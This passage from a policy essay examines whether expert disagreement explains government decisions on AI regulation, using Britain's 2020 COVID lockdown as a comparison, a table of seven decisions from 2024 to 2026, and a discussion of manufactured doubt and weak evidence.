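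The scientists still disagreed. A day after Johnson's announcement, newspapers reported on an Oxford model in which up to half the population might already have caught the virus, which would have meant it was far less deadly than Imperial assumed.

Disagreement delayed the decision less than one might expect, partly because some of it didn't affect what the government should do. On 16 March official advisers thought cases were doubling every five to six days, but by 23 March hospital data suggested every three to four. Both estimates implied that hospitals would soon run out of intensive care beds. If one-eighth of the beds were full, three more doublings would fill them, which would take about 16 days at the slower rate and about 10 at the faster one.

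The government may also have acted because hospitals in Lombardy, Italy, were overwhelmed and Italy, Spain and France had already imposed lockdowns. The news from Lombardy may have influenced its decision more than the models did.

The comparison with AI is weakest here. In March 2020, two weeks of waiting produced a lot of evidence, though the delay led to many deaths. Policymakers could also already see the bad outcome in another country. Epidemiologists disagreed, but they shared a well-tested theory of how infections spread. Nobody has a tested model of how people might lose control of AI, so the third layer of uncertainty described by Berger and colleagues dominates for AI catastrophe.

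### Cause or justification

| Decision | Result | Official reason | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | Wait | Badly designed bill, too little analysis | Importance of the AI industry |
| California, 2025 | Act, with disclosure rules | Protect the public and let industry grow | Low cost to companies |
| US order, June 2026 | Voluntary early access | Security without heavy regulation | Lobbying by technology leaders |
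| US export controls, June 2026 | Act, then reverse | National security | Dispute with Anthropic, fear of China |
| EU, high-risk duties | Wait | Standards not ready | Lobbying, fear of falling behind |
| China, November 2026 | Promise to act | Safety of AI systems | Political control, rivalry with the US |
| Britain, March 2020 | Act | Protect hospitals | Events in Italy, other countries' lockdowns |

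Experts disagreed in every case, yet some governments acted and others waited, so disagreement alone can't explain the choice. The Trump administration is the clearest example. Between 21 May and 12 June, it went from postponing a voluntary scheme to forcing two models off the market, and experts' views on AI can't have changed much in that time.

One difference between those dates is that by June the government had a warning about a particular product, from a company it trusted, and could respond that day. Britain's ministers also acted when the threat became specific and close. By contrast, nobody could tell Newsom which model would cause a catastrophe or when. Governments may act despite disagreement when a warning is concrete, even if the evidence turns out to be thin, as it did with Fable. This is only a guess, since it rests on two examples.

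Disagreement seems more closely tied to the kind of measure governments choose. SB 53, the EU's duties for general-purpose models and Trump's order are all meant to give officials or the public more information, and none prevents companies from building a more capable model. One would expect such measures from governments that face an evidence dilemma and want to learn more before going further. Governments that wanted to look busy without upsetting an important industry might also choose them.

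It is hard to tell from officials' words whether they sincerely want better evidence or are manufacturing doubt. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with a quiz in which readers guess who made three calls for more evidence, with the subject of each hidden. One is from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047, one from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, and one from a climate sceptic in 1990. The three sound alike, which is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but the resemblance doesn't reveal anyone's motive, because people who sincerely want better evidence use the same words.

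Suppose a governor who vetoes a bill because experts disagree would appeal to science 90% of the time, and one who vetoes it to protect an industry would do so 80% of the time. Someone who initially thinks the two motives equally likely should raise the probability that disagreement was the real reason only from 50% to about 53% after reading such an appeal in the veto message.

Considering the cases together doesn't help much either. Expert disagreement, industry pressure, foreign rivalry and cost can each be high or low, which gives 16 combinations, but the table has only seven decisions. It has no case in which AI experts agreed, so it can't show what the same governments would have done without the dispute. The decisions also aren't independent, since Mythos prompted both U.S. federal decisions, and China and the EU watch what Washington does. Finally, the table includes only cases that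 made the news, so it would miss a government that quietly ignored AI because its experts disagreed.

Internal documents would be better evidence, because they could show whether officials discussed the experts' estimates before they decided or only afterwards. A lawsuit may make some of these documents public. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework the White House could use to review advanced models.
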